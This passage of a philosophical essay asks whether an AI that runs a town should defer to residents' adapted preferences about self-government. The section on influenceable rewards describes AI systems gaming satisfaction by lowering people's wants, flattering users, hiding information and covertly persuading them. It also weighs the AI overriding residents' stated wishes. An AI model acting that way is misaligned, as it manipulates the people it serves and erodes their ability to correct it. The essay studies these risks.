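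Overriding the residents would also take power from them a second time. The AI already decides about their roads and schools. Now it has asked them a question about how they are governed, perhaps the only such question in forty years, and is considering ignoring their answer because they have had too little practice at governing themselves. Begon, in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, warns that refusing to trust what marginalised people say they want can itself be an injustice, and an excuse for interfering with them. If the AI would believe a "yes" but attributes a "no" to adaptation, nothing the residents say can change its mind, even if they are right that the town does well without a council.

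A critic can reply that giving people *more* power hardly counts as overriding them. The AI would not take anyone's garden away, and residents with no interest in the council could ignore it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a 2026 paper, goes further and proposes that an AI should promote people's power instead of trying to serve their current goals, which change and which an AI cannot reliably identify. It measures power by people's capability to attain a wide range of possible goals, combined fairly across people and over time. Such an AI might reopen the council regardless of the survey results, if that left people able to achieve more. The proposal is theoretical so far, and its working hypothesis is that an AI that ignores people's actual goals could still be useful to them as well as safe.

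The reply only somewhat weakens the case for deference. A council's decisions would bind everyone, including the people who ignored it, and those people would lose the AI's management of whatever the council took over. A vote imposes less on them than a medical treatment or a religion would, but they still said they did not want one.

### Two ways of getting it wrong

The AI could withhold something the residents would have valued, or press on them something they really do not want. If it wrongly reopens the council, it will soon hear complaints about the meetings and the accounts, and residents can elect councillors who promise to hand everything back. But it may hear nothing if it wrongly leaves the council closed, because the people who would have valued a council don't know what they are missing.

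The council's closure also gets harder to undo over time. In thirty years, almost everyone who has ever voted in a council election will be dead or at least eighty-eight. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people routinely delegate decisions while retaining ways to change objectives, rules and who has authority. The town still has some of those ways, but they weaken as fewer people remember how to use them. Respecting the residents' "no" this year probably does little harm, but the harm builds up if the AI treats that "no" as final and lets the residents lose the ability to change their decision.

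A rough calculation shows how much it could matter how quickly a mistake is corrected. Suppose the AI thinks there is only a 20% chance that the residents would come to value a council. Suppose also that a year of wrongly going without a council is as bad as a year of wrongly having one, but that wrongly leaving it closed would last thirty years and wrongly reopening it only four. The expected harm of leaving the council closed is then 0.2 × 30, or 6 bad years, and the expected harm of reopening it is 0.8 × 4, or 3.2. Reopening is the better choice even though the residents will probably turn out not to want it. But if a year with an unwanted council is three times as bad as a year without one they would have valued, the expected harm of reopening rises to 9.6, and the AI should defer.

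So the answer depends on how bad the AI thinks each year is, which the residents have not told it. The calculation also treats going against their stated wishes as one more harm to weigh, though many people would say the AI has no right to do it. And the second mistake will last only four years if the AI, after ignoring this "no", accepts the residents' next one.

The comparison comes out differently for other goods. If a surgeon operates on a contented patient against her will, nobody can undo the operation, but if the surgeon holds off, the patient can usually choose to have it later. And an AI that reasoned this way about everything people did not miss could fill their lives with clubs, classes and committees they had declined. The argument from speed of correction is strongest for something like a council, which people can close and which gives them the means to do so.

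### Residents who never had a council

Much of this assumes that the residents once had something and lost it. In *The Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, an essay from the early 1550s, the French judge and writer Étienne de La Boétie distinguished people who lose their freedom from those born afterwards. The first generation submits because it has to. Its children "obey without regret" because they know no other condition and take their own to be natural. La Boétie added that even a careless heir sometimes checks his father's account books to make sure he is getting everything he is due. Nobody forced the town to give up its council, but the nurse is in roughly the position of the second generation, and it may never have occurred to her to ask whether she is missing something she was due.

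If the retired councillor changes her mind after rereading her old letters, the AI can restore what she had. The nurse never had a say or wanted one, so it is slightly wrong to say that the AI ratifies *her* loss by deferring to her. If something is wrong with her position, it must be that she was entitled to a say from the start, and that the councillors gave away something that also belonged to later residents. That is a claim about what people are owed, and no study of how her wants formed could establish it.

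The satisfaction score also fails to flag her case. She has had 30 and aspired to 32 all her life, so the AI never sees a drop. Suppose a third of the town's residents remember the council and still aspire to 60, while everyone else is like the nurse. The average satisfaction is then about 0.79, almost what it was before the closure. As the older residents die, the AI would record a steady rise to 0.94, although nobody's life has improved.

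It is hard to say whether the case for deferring is stronger for the nurse or the councillor. Nothing in the nurse's past conflicts with her answer, so an AI that overrode it could not claim to be acting for her earlier self. But unlike the councillor, she does not know what she is turning down.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) offers a standard that does not depend on anyone's earlier wants. It defines the value of a system or institution as the lasting difference it makes to people's capabilities to flourish, compared with a credible alternative. An AI using this standard would compare the nurse's life with the life she could otherwise have, rather than with a past she never lived through. Ruan counts the capacity to revise one's ends as part of value, along with informed choice, the ability to contest decisions and the freedom to leave an arrangement. Ruan warns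 that an AI might pursue a person's stated objective while steadily narrowing her ability to revise it. On this account, convenience cannot make up for a loss of agency below certain minimum levels.

By this standard, the nurse could be right about what she wants and still be missing something if she could not come to want anything else. The AI would have to find out whether she could change her mind about self-government if she had reason to, and whether changing it would have any effect. She can read about councils, and the AI has promised to reopen this one if most residents agree. But nobody around her argues about how to run anything larger than a household, so little prompts her to think about self-government.

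She might still ask why the ability to revise her ends should matter so much when she is happy with the ends she has. Ruan answers that no formula can set the minimum levels, and that they need democratic justification and the community's involvement. In the town, however, only the AI whose position is in question could organise such a discussion.

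## What happens when the AI that satisfies people's wants also shapes them?

If the AI organised a discussion of its own position, it could also sway the outcome. The example has assumed so far that the AI hasn't tried to influence what the residents think of it. That assumption is hard to keep if its designers reward it for satisfying people's wants, because it can then earn more reward either by giving people more or by getting them to want less, and the second may be easier.

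### The price of lowering a want

In the year the council closed, the residents had 30 points of influence and aspired to 100, so their satisfaction was 0.30. To bring it back to 0.80, the AI can either add 50 points of influence or lower their aspirations by 62.5 points. Suppose adding a point of influence costs £10,000, in elections, staff and slower decisions, while lowering aspirations by a point costs £1,000, mostly for positive articles about towns that manage without a council. Restoring influence then costs £500,000, and lowering aspirations costs £62,500, an eighth as much.

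In general, if the AI aims for a satisfaction of *s*, lowering aspirations is cheaper than restoring influence whenever a point of aspiration costs less than *s* times as much as a point of influence. With a target of 0.80, restoring influence would be cheaper only if the articles cost more than £8,000 a point. With a target of 0.95, the threshold is £9,500. A higher target therefore gives the AI slightly more reason to lower people's aspirations.

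These prices are invented, and real ones could reverse the comparison. Burchardt's British figures suggest that aspirations fall less easily than they rise, which would make lowering them expensive. But they also suggest that restoring influence could be expensive, because people who regain some may soon want more. If the residents came to aspire to 120, the AI would have to raise their influence to 96 to reach 0.80, which would cost £660,000.

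The AI can shape people's wants without anyone intending it. Suppose it sends out several versions of a newsletter and keeps the one that produces the highest satisfaction. Over the years it will collect articles that make people expect less, along with articles that tell them something useful, and no one will be able to tell which are which from the satisfaction scores.

### Which Bob should decide?

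Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their first example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. But the assistant's training has rewarded it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

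In the usual mathematical model of an AI making decisions, each action changes the situation, and a reward function scores every step. The AI looks for the policy, or way of choosing actions, that has the highest expected total score. The reward function never changes, so the model can't represent people changing their minds. Carroll and colleagues add a person's state of mind, written θ, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates things, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods. An action *a* can now change both the situation, from *s* to *s′*, and her state of mind. The score for a step is R_θ(*s*, *a*, *s′*), so the same event can get different scores under different states of mind.

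Their simplest example is Bob, who would rather his AI never showed him conspiracy theories. If it does show him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see more. The original Bob thinks the AI should never show them, and the converted Bob thinks it always should. No policy is best according to both, so the designers have to choose which Bob's preferences to use when evaluating the AI.

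They might let Bob score each step by his preferences at the time. This sounds respectful, and an AI that simply defers to people year after year does something close to it. The first conspiracy theory scores −100 because Bob still dislikes the idea, but each later one scores +100 because he has come to like it, so from the third step onwards the AI does better by converting him. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems that learn from clicks roughly follow this standard.

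If the final Bob judges everything, the AI has even more freedom, because the original Bob's objections no longer count. Carroll and colleagues compare this to training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which can reward the chatbots for flattering people and hiding information.

Using Bob's initial preferences protects him only if the AI learns them before he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Otherwise, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and will convert him again if he ever stops believing them. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because the converted Bob will ask for more conspiracy theories. The town's AI would face the same problem if it started from this year's survey. If it had used a survey from before the council closed, it would now be forcing a council on the nurse to satisfy the preferences of people who have mostly died.

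Serving a person's initial preferences can also lead an AI to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek longs to be a poet but does nothing about it, and would hate being one. An AI that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he is miserable the whole time.

### Planning forty years ahead

How far ahead an AI plans also matters. Carroll and colleagues prove this for simple cases in which people can have only two sets of preferences and cannot go back once they have changed. If people's long-run average satisfaction would be higher after the change than it could be without it, an AI that maximises satisfaction as people feel it at the time will cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

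Suppose reopening the town's council would keep satisfaction at 0.80 every year. If the AI instead leaves it closed and campaigns to lower aspirations, the campaign annoys people and satisfaction stays at 0.40 for five years, then rises to 0.94 permanently. Compared with reopening the council, this loses 0.40 a year for five years, or 2 in all, and then gains 0.14 a year, so total satisfaction is higher from the twentieth year on. The AI would therefore reopen the council if it planned ten years ahead, but would talk the residents out of wanting it if it planned forty years ahead.

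Planning over shorter periods removes some of these incentives but creates others. Clickbait pleases people now and disappoints them later, so an AI that looks only one step ahead will use it, whereas one that looks further ahead may avoid it. Carroll and colleagues therefore consider short-sightedness as one of five further standards, each of which has its own problem:

| Standard | How an AI would apply it | What goes wrong |
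|---|---|---|
| Natural change | Score each step by the preferences people would probably have had by then if the AI had done nothing | The AI cannot help people improve on that course, and may still push them off it, as with Derek |
| Current preferences with a constraint | Satisfy people as they are at the time, but only in ways that leave their preferences developing as they would have without the AI | In most of the examples, only inaction qualifies |
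| Short-sightedness | Look only one step ahead | The AI is less capable and still has reason to use tricks like clickbait |
| One privileged standpoint | Choose one state of mind as the correct judge, as Yudkowsky does with extrapolated volition | Someone has to choose it, and serving it can still change people |
| Unambiguous benefit | Act only if every state of mind the person could reach rates the result at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

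Several of these standards compare the AI's actions with what would happen if it did nothing, but in the town it is unclear what doing nothing would mean. If it means carrying on with the council closed, then reopening the council fails the test of unambiguous benefit, because the nurse as she is now would rate reopening as worse. If it means that the AI stops running the town, the buses stop too, and almost anything the AI does counts as a benefit, including keeping the council closed. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice.

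Manipulation and education also look the same in the mathematics. If we replace the conspiracy theories in Bob's example with reading lessons and keep the same scores, he dislikes the first lesson but later wants more. Most people would now be glad that the AI went ahead. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept a very cautious AI or make hard judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. Still, they point out that people help one another in acceptable ways without having settled whose preferences count, and that an AI might manage it too. Christiano made much the same reply to Soares, but human helpers rarely run the schools, the newspaper and the opinion polls of the people they help.

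### Limits on how an AI changes people

*Constructive Alignment* objects that the test of unambiguous benefit would recommend inaction in most real situations. It also argues that AI systems which people use constantly can't avoid shaping what those people want, so designers should control how they do it. On this proposal, an AI pursues its best estimate of people's well-being, but within five limits:

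- It should not create too much conflict among a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
- At the end of the period, she should not look back on the result with too much regret.
- Her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some chosen baseline.
- The factual beliefs that shape her preferences should not become less accurate.
- The less certain the AI is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open, including her ability to come to want something else.

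The AI could gradually lower people's wants and still satisfy the first two limits. A resident who no longer wants a say has less inner conflict than one who wants it and can't have it, and if the AI asks her after forty years whether she regrets anything, she will say no. The limit on false beliefs would help more, since it would forbid the AI to convince people that councils always go bankrupt. But a resident could lose interest in governing herself without believing anything false.

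How much the third limit restrains the AI depends on the baseline. Suppose the residents' aspirations would have fallen from 100 to 40 under the AI's rule anyway, and the newsletters lowered them to 32. The AI moved them by 8 points compared with AI rule without newsletters, but by 68 compared with a town that had kept its council and its old aspirations. *Constructive Alignment* allows different baselines in different settings, and suggests a human tutor as the comparison for an AI that teaches. It also acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention doesn't work where people's preferences already reflect harms such as discrimination or addiction. In those cases, the AI may have to intervene to protect their agency. The town has a similar problem after forty years, because even a hands-off AI would be starting from wants that its own rule helped to form.

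It would also be hard to measure how much any one resident's preferences had changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeatedly asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. When the same pair came up again within about two weeks, people changed their answer 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to have changed how they decided, while others may have been tired or distracted. Averaging over a whole town would remove much of this noise, but the AI would still not know which individuals had changed their minds, or why.

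The limit concerning uncertainty is probably the most useful one for the town. An AI that was unsure whether the residents wanted a council would make sure they could still have one. But this limit weakens as the AI becomes more confident, and forty years of people saying no could make it very confident.

### Conversations that people liked and later regretted

There is now some evidence about how AI systems affect their users' judgement. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Researchers usually can't see what a user truly values or what she does after the conversation, so the study mostly measured *disempowerment potential*,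 the risk that a conversation leads to one of these results.

About 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, about 1 in 2,100 to distort her value judgements and about 1 in 6,000 to distort her actions. Mild potential was far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle were the riskiest, and roughly 8% of them had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of distortion. At these rates, a service with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

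Disempowerment in this sense is different from losing influence over outcomes. According to the study, even a prisoner can be empowered within her situation if she understands it and acts on her own values. By the same reasoning, a resident who knows exactly how the town works, and leaves it to the AI because she would rather garden, is not disempowered. The study therefore cannot measure the kind of relative disempowerment the town has undergone, though it can suggest how people's judgement might weaken as that happens.

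The higher approval ratings for risky conversations come from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Approval fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted on a value judgement or plan that was not really her own. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it. "It wasn't me," they wrote. Part of this drop comes from the method, because the researchers often identified such cases by the users' regret.

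The exception was users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them. They still rated their conversations *more* favourably than average, and most expressed continued belief. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, found something similar in experiments with about 4,000 Americans. People whose AI argued for a conspiracy theory considered the AI more informative, and trusted AI more afterwards, than people whose AI argued against one. The first group changed their minds again when the researchers corrected the claims.

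Someone with a false belief may never come across anything that contradicts it, though she would soon hear about it if a message she sent upset her sister. A lowered aspiration is more like the false belief, because a resident who expects less of her town will find that the town meets her expectations. The correction in Costello and colleagues' experiments is encouraging, but it came from people who knew what the AI had got wrong and had no stake in maintaining the mistake.

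The users asked Claude what to do or whether they were in the right, and mostly accepted the answer. Claude rarely had to push them, and Anthropic, the company that makes it, observes that they were not passively manipulated. So an AI could come to make more and more of people's decisions just by being obliging.

It is less clear whether training encourages this. Developers often train an assistant with the help of a preference model, which scores its answers by how much people would probably like them. *Who's in Charge?* tested one such model on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers, using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each. Picking from more answers barely changed how often the chosen answer was disempowering. The model had been trained to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset users' liking for such answers. So the incentive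 to please people at the expense of their judgement was weaker in this test than the raw ratings suggest, but the preference model's scores did little to discourage disempowering answers either.

### Eight weeks and forty years

An AI could also set out to change people's minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday tasks. After the first four weeks, some people's chatbots argued against their opinion of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally over the next eight weeks. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion.

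The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point change could easily be due to chance, but a finer measure combining three questions detected a small covert effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. The success of open persuasion is unsurprising, since Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems beat even world championship debaters and professional canvassers at changing people's minds.

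The covert chatbot seldom had an opening to argue for basic income. It brought up the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and never did so with four in ten of the people it was supposed to persuade. People whose habits gave it more openings were no more persuaded. Its users also thought it slightly more biased than the ordinary chatbot and were less inclined to keep using it. Velez and colleagues expect this to deter companies from covert persuasion, since their customers can leave.

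These results count against the idea that any AI could quietly talk people out of their wants within a few months. But the town's AI has advantages that the chatbot lacked. It runs the schools, so it can decide whether children learn about councils, without waiting for someone to mention them. The residents can't easily switch to a different AI. It also doesn't need to argue, because if it answers every letter within the hour and lets the one remaining public meeting drag on in a cold hall, people will conclude for themselves that writing to the AI works better than meeting.

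We cannot work out the effect of forty years from an eight-week experiment. A straight-line projection fails, because a shift of 1 point every eight weeks would add up to 260 points in forty years on a 100-point scale. The true effect could level off almost at once or fade when people hear the other side. It could also grow as the people who remember another arrangement die, which no study of a few thousand adults over one summer could detect. Velez and colleagues saw no clear sign that the effect was growing from week to week, but their participants still had newspapers, friends and elections independent of the chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* looked at single conversations, so it could not follow a user who asked for advice every day for years and gradually stopped trusting her own judgement.

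An opinion about a policy is also different from an aspiration. A person can decide that basic income is a bad idea and still expect to have a say in it. To learn how dependence affects what people expect for themselves, researchers would need to follow them for decades and compare them with similar people who lived without such an AI. If nearly everyone depends on one by then, there will be no comparison group. Some of the best evidence on that timescale comes from East Germans, who still wanted more from the state years after reunification, but the regime they had lived under was far less pleasant to deal with than the town's AI.

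### Willing subjects

In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), Mill made the argument about instilled wants that Nussbaum drew on. He wrote that other masters relied on fear, but men wanted women's sentiments as well as their obedience, "not a forced slave but a willing one". A woman's contentment with her position was therefore poor evidence that the position was good for her, because the men who benefited from her contentment had worked to create it.

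An AI whose designers reward it for people's satisfaction has a similar interest in their sentiments, even if it feels nothing about them, because it is scored on how the residents feel about their lives. A ruler who needs only taxes and obedience can ignore what his subjects think of him as long as they comply. Mill also observed that people under a long-established power first complain about how their rulers use it, not about the power itself. The neighbour who is cross about the swimming pool is making this first kind of complaint. Hardly anyone in the town objects to AI rule as such, which is what Mill would have expected whether or not the rule was good.

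If the AI has deliberately lowered people's aspirations, it cannot justify its position by their contentment, any more than Bob's new enthusiasm justifies converting him. The case is harder if the AI did not deliberately lower them and only benefits from the result, as Elster thought was true of most rulers. Such an AI could reasonably rely on the residents' contentment in many decisions, such as whether to change the bus timetable or trouble the retired councillor about her old job. But when it cites their contentment as a reason for staying in charge, it is relying on evidence that it had the motive and means to influence, and the residents have only its word that it didn't.

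English courts deal with a similar conflict when a client makes a large gift to her solicitor. They presume that he influenced her, and he must show that she gave it freely, usually by showing that she had independent advice. Although the client may have been sincere and the solicitor honest, the law puts the burden of proof on him because he had the influence and received the gift.

Democratic governments also run schools and gain when voters are content, yet most people think they may cite an election result as a reason to stay in office. One might therefore object that this standard is too strict for any government to meet. But elected governments, unlike the town's AI, have opponents who spend the whole campaign telling voters to expect more. The AI has had no opponent for forty years, so the residents have never had to defend their contentment, however sincere, against someone who wanted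 them to be dissatisfied.

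## Does correcting for adaptation require the benefactor's own standard of a good life?

Suppose the AI doesn't take the residents' contentment at face value and tries to correct for forty years of adaptation. People adapt to many things harmlessly, as Nussbaum did when she gave up on becoming an opera singer, so the AI has to decide which missing wants matter. Without some standard, it has no reason to treat the nurse's lack of interest in voting differently from a lack of interest in singing. But if it applies a standard she doesn't share, it is helping her on its own terms rather than hers.

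The dilemma would disappear if the AI could correct people's adaptive preferences without assuming anything about what they should want. Nussbaum argues that any procedure strong enough to correct them introduces values. Her best evidence is that two utilitarians who wanted people's own preferences to decide everything each had to add values to reach conclusions they could accept.

### Harsanyi and Brandt

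The economist John Harsanyi held that a person's own wants are the only ultimate test of what is good for her. But he also thought it absurd to say that we have the same duty to satisfy people's unreasonable wants as their reasonable ones. He therefore distinguished manifest preferences, which people show in their behaviour, from true preferences, which he thought society should satisfy. A person's true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice.

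Correcting someone's facts and logic is fairly neutral, but Harsanyi's procedure also requires the right state of mind, which he doesn't describe. Nussbaum points out that Vasanti, who was afraid of her husband and of destitution, was surely not in it. If the right state of mind excludes fear, subordination and a low opinion of oneself, Harsanyi has added values to his procedure.

Nussbaum makes the same point about SEWA, an Indian organisation of self-employed women. Its members watch videos of women like themselves doing new things, and one member, a vegetable vendor who makes the films, reports that this gives viewers confidence to try new things too. It is natural to think that these videos bring out what the women truly want, but few people would say the same of videos that taught women to hide at home or to expect beatings. Nussbaum doubts that anyone can distinguish the two kinds of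 video without relying on the idea that self-respect and economic independence are good.

Harsanyi also refused to count preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even if they were a person's true preferences. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone in a moral community, so it should not count the hostile part of a person's character. If some of the nine in ten want the council closed just to annoy the neighbours who miss it, Harsanyi would have the AI ignore that preference. That seems right, but it relies on a view about how people should treat one another.

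Sen showed in 1970 that preferences about other people's lives cause problems even without malice. Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, would next like to read it himself, and would hate it to go unread. If each man decides about his own reading, nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it, and Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so every outcome ranks below another. To choose one, society must either overrule something both men prefer or take a private choice away from one of them, and their preferences don't determine which.

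Brandt, the philosopher behind the boy who wanted to ride a roller coaster at fifty, tried harder to keep values out. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed what he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person reflects repeatedly on the available information, without evaluative language, rewards, punishments, artificially induced moods or the influence of anyone's prestige. Her desire is rational if it would survive this process or arise from it. Brandt expected the process to remove four kinds of mistaken desire:

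- desires that depend on false beliefs;
- desires that generalise from untypical examples;
- attitudes that people pick up from their culture and would not have formed by experience, such as disdain for collecting rubbish or for marrying someone of another race;
- desires that early deprivation has exaggerated, as in the case of a man who grew up poor in the Depression, became wealthy, and still ate stale bread and bought second-hand clothes.

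Nussbaum shares most of Brandt's opinions but doesn't think his method produces them. An untaught child would not look down on rubbish collectors, but might also have no concern for the poor and no love of free speech. If Brandt's therapy removes whatever people learned only from their culture, it removes that concern and that love too. And no one can call a wish to save money exaggerated without some idea of how much money matters.

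In the town, Brandt's therapy might stop the nurse from feeling that a vote on the buses is an odd thing to want. It might also end a younger resident's enthusiasm for councils, if he got it from his grandmother's stories. The AI could be left with residents who had no view either way.

Nussbaum concludes from cases like these that any acceptable procedure will contain so many values that it becomes an account of what is good for people. The examples support only the weaker conclusion that a procedure needs some values. Harsanyi and Brandt mainly assumed that people count equally, that they should know the facts, and that they should not be afraid or in awe of whoever is advising them. These assumptions concern how people form their wants and treat one another, so someone can accept all of them and have no opinion on whether voting, play or contact with nature belongs in a good life.

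A thin standard tends to expand to include much of what a fuller one would, because people need food to judge without desperation and schools to know the facts. But the town's residents already have food, schools and safety, so a thin standard gives the AI little reason to reopen the council, whereas a full one might give it a strong reason.

### Wants that depend on not knowing why

Procedural accounts try to assume as little as possible about what a good life is. Elster's test is whether the person was free to do otherwise. Ben Colburn, in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011), agrees with Elster that adaptation undermines autonomy but thinks Elster never properly explained why. Colburn's explanation is that adaptive preferences are covertly influenced, meaning that the person cannot be aware of the real explanation for the preference while it operates. The fox cannot go on thinking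 the grapes are sour once he sees that he thinks so only because he can't reach them, whereas a Stoic can know exactly why he has come to want less and still want less.

The AI could tell the retired councillor that she may have turned against the meetings because she couldn't have them. If her dislike depended on not seeing this, it should weaken. The nurse would easily pass this test. She can accept that she doesn't care about voting because she grew up where nobody voted, just as she can accept that she speaks English because her parents did. On Colburn's account, the AI should probably defer to the nurse and to most of the town.

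Critics think this lets too many preferences through. Khader (2009), in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, grants that procedural accounts are attractive, because they promise to identify adaptive preferences without taking sides between moral outlooks. But she argues, with examples from development work, that they fail to pick out the preferences people find troubling and give public institutions poor guidance. A woman may know perfectly well that she eats last because her mother taught her to, and still be malnourished. Khader concludes that identifying adaptive preferences requires a theory of the good. (Procedural accounts are not entirely neutral either, since a monk who has vowed obedience may not care much about having chosen his own wants.)

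### Khader's minimal flourishing

Khader's own theory of the good is deliberately vague. In her 2011 book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she calls a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that were bad for basic flourishing, and "we believe" that the person might be persuaded to change it if they examined it and experienced better conditions. Khader avoids saying that the bad conditions caused the preference, because she doesn't want to portray people as mere products of their circumstances. She also rejects the idea that people with adaptive preferences don't care about their own good, since they usually want many things that are good for them and neglect only some.

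A vague standard lets the benefactor and the people concerned work out the details together. It also makes it easier for people from different cultures to agree that hunger and beatings are bad. But it doesn't settle whether the town's residents have adaptive preferences. They are flourishing by most minimal standards, and Khader warns benefactors against confusing difference with deprivation. An AI that pities them for having no council may be making that mistake. If, however, basic flourishing includes a say in how one's town works, most of the nine in ten do have adaptive preferences.

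The condition about persuasion restrains a field worker with a few leaflets, who has to leave alone the preferences that people would keep after thinking them over. It would restrain a powerful AI much less, because the AI could correctly believe that it might persuade nearly anyone of nearly anything. The AI would instead have to ask whether the nurse would change her mind if she examined her view without a very skilled advocate present.

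In her review of Khader's book, the philosopher Ann Cudd objects to its case against theories that treat adapted people as less autonomous. As Cudd reads it, Khader rejects these theories largely because they would encourage disrespectful or ineffective policies, such as telling people to abandon their culture. But a policy can be disrespectful even if the theory behind it is true. Cudd also asks why anyone would call a preference adaptive when the person is choosing sensibly among bad options. She faults the options rather than the preferences in Khader's example of a woman who risks HIV because refusing unprotected sex would anger the husband she depends on for income and safety.

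*The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) supports Khader's general approach but proposes separating the different states of mind that development writers all call adaptive preferences. This distinction would help the AI. The neighbour who wants a say about the swimming pool has adapted his beliefs about what is possible, and the AI can correct them with a letter. If the nurse has adapted, she has adapted her values, and changing those would intrude much further into her life.

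### A list with a rule attached

Nussbaum gives a more definite answer by listing ten capabilities that every government should secure for everyone: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment, which includes taking part in political choices. When a society chooses its basic principles, she would count a habituated preference to have these capabilities but not an equally habituated preference to go without any of them.

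This rule largely settles what the AI should do. If running the town's affairs is part of having control over one's environment, the nurse's "no" is no reason against reopening the council, while the wishes of the one in ten who want it back count fully, even when they come from habit. The AI should reopen the council and leave everyone free to ignore it.

Nussbaum denies that this is paternalistic. A government can protect freedom of worship for everyone without asking whether each citizen wants it, and still let people worship as they please or not at all. Similarly, she discounts people's mistaken preferences only when a society is deciding which opportunities to guarantee. After that, people may act on whatever preferences they have.

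Nussbaum also gives people's desires a modest role in justifying her list. When they are informed and free from intimidation, she treats them as evidence that a capability belongs on it. She once thought of property only as a means to other things, but gave it a more prominent place after finding how much women in India cared about owning land. She added relations with other species because Scandinavian colleagues insisted on it. Some South Asian participants thought this a romantic indulgence when people were suffering, and she considers the question unresolved. So people can change the list by arguing with her, but it is still her list, and it would be the AI's if the AI adopted it for the town.

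### Whose convictions can count?

The strongest objection to this rule comes from *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (Terlazzo 2014), which distinguishes two kinds of respect. Primary recognition respect, which Nussbaum's approach includes, means letting people live by their own convictions. Secondary recognition respect means treating people as authorities on their own good. Terlazzo argues that a state fails to show this second kind when it declares that certain things are part of any fully human life, because it tells people who disagree that their deepest convictions are false.

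When a state asserts a moral truth, it divides citizens into those who see that truth and those who don't. The Declaration of Independence does this by holding that all men are created equal. A law that some people dislike need not have this effect. For example, the US Constitution gives each state two senators, which is just a rule for living together. Terlazzo allows that a state may sometimes have good reason to assert moral truths, as post-war Germany did to protect the people neo-Nazis were targeting, but thinks it should avoid doing so where it can.

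People who began with less fare worst under the rule. Suppose the councillor's former colleague and the nurse both conclude, after long thought, that a vote in town affairs has no value for them. Nobody suspects him of adapting to deprivation, because he has had a vote. The nurse has never had a vote, but she spends a year reading about councils, lives for a while in a town that has one, and comes home with the same view. On Terlazzo's reading of Nussbaum, a person really has a capability only if she can see its value, so the nurse can stop having an adaptive preference only by changing her mind. Her view therefore still counts as adaptive, unlike his, although they hold it for equally good reasons.

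Nussbaum never sets out a full account of adaptive preferences, so Terlazzo has to reconstruct one, and Nussbaum could reject the reconstruction. She could also reply that guaranteeing the nurse a vote doesn't require telling her she is wrong about her own life. But the AI would still have to explain why it ignored the nurse's answer. It would be respectful enough to say "You don't need to value this, but other people may," but not "You value the wrong things because of how you grew up."

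Terlazzo sketches an alternative in which preferences are adaptive if the people who have them would probably not want to keep them after considered reflection in better circumstances. The benefactor can still use a list like Nussbaum's, but only to identify what may be hindering people's reflection. Hunger, fear and lack of schooling count as obstacles because they make it hard to imagine wanting anything else. Once those obstacles are gone and people have reconsidered, the benefactor accepts whatever they want, even if it isn't on the list.

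This makes the nurse's "no" provisional. The AI should make sure she can seriously consider living with a council, and if she still doesn't want one, it should believe her. But someone has to decide what counts as "better circumstances", and an AI that thought self-government essential could keep deciding that hers were not yet good enough. Still, it is a considerable improvement for the benefactor to set a standard for what people should be able to consider before deciding, rather than for what they should want.

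### A formal line between assistance and paternalism

Designers of AI systems have begun to use capabilities for the same problem. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, offer a mathematical model that combines a minimum for everyone with each person's own idea of a good life. A person starts with resources *x*, such as money, books or access to an AI. What she can do with them depends on her own characteristics *c*, such as whether she can read, and on social conditions *s*, such as whether there is a bus to the library. If she uses her resources in a way *f*, she achieves a bundle of functionings:

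*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*)

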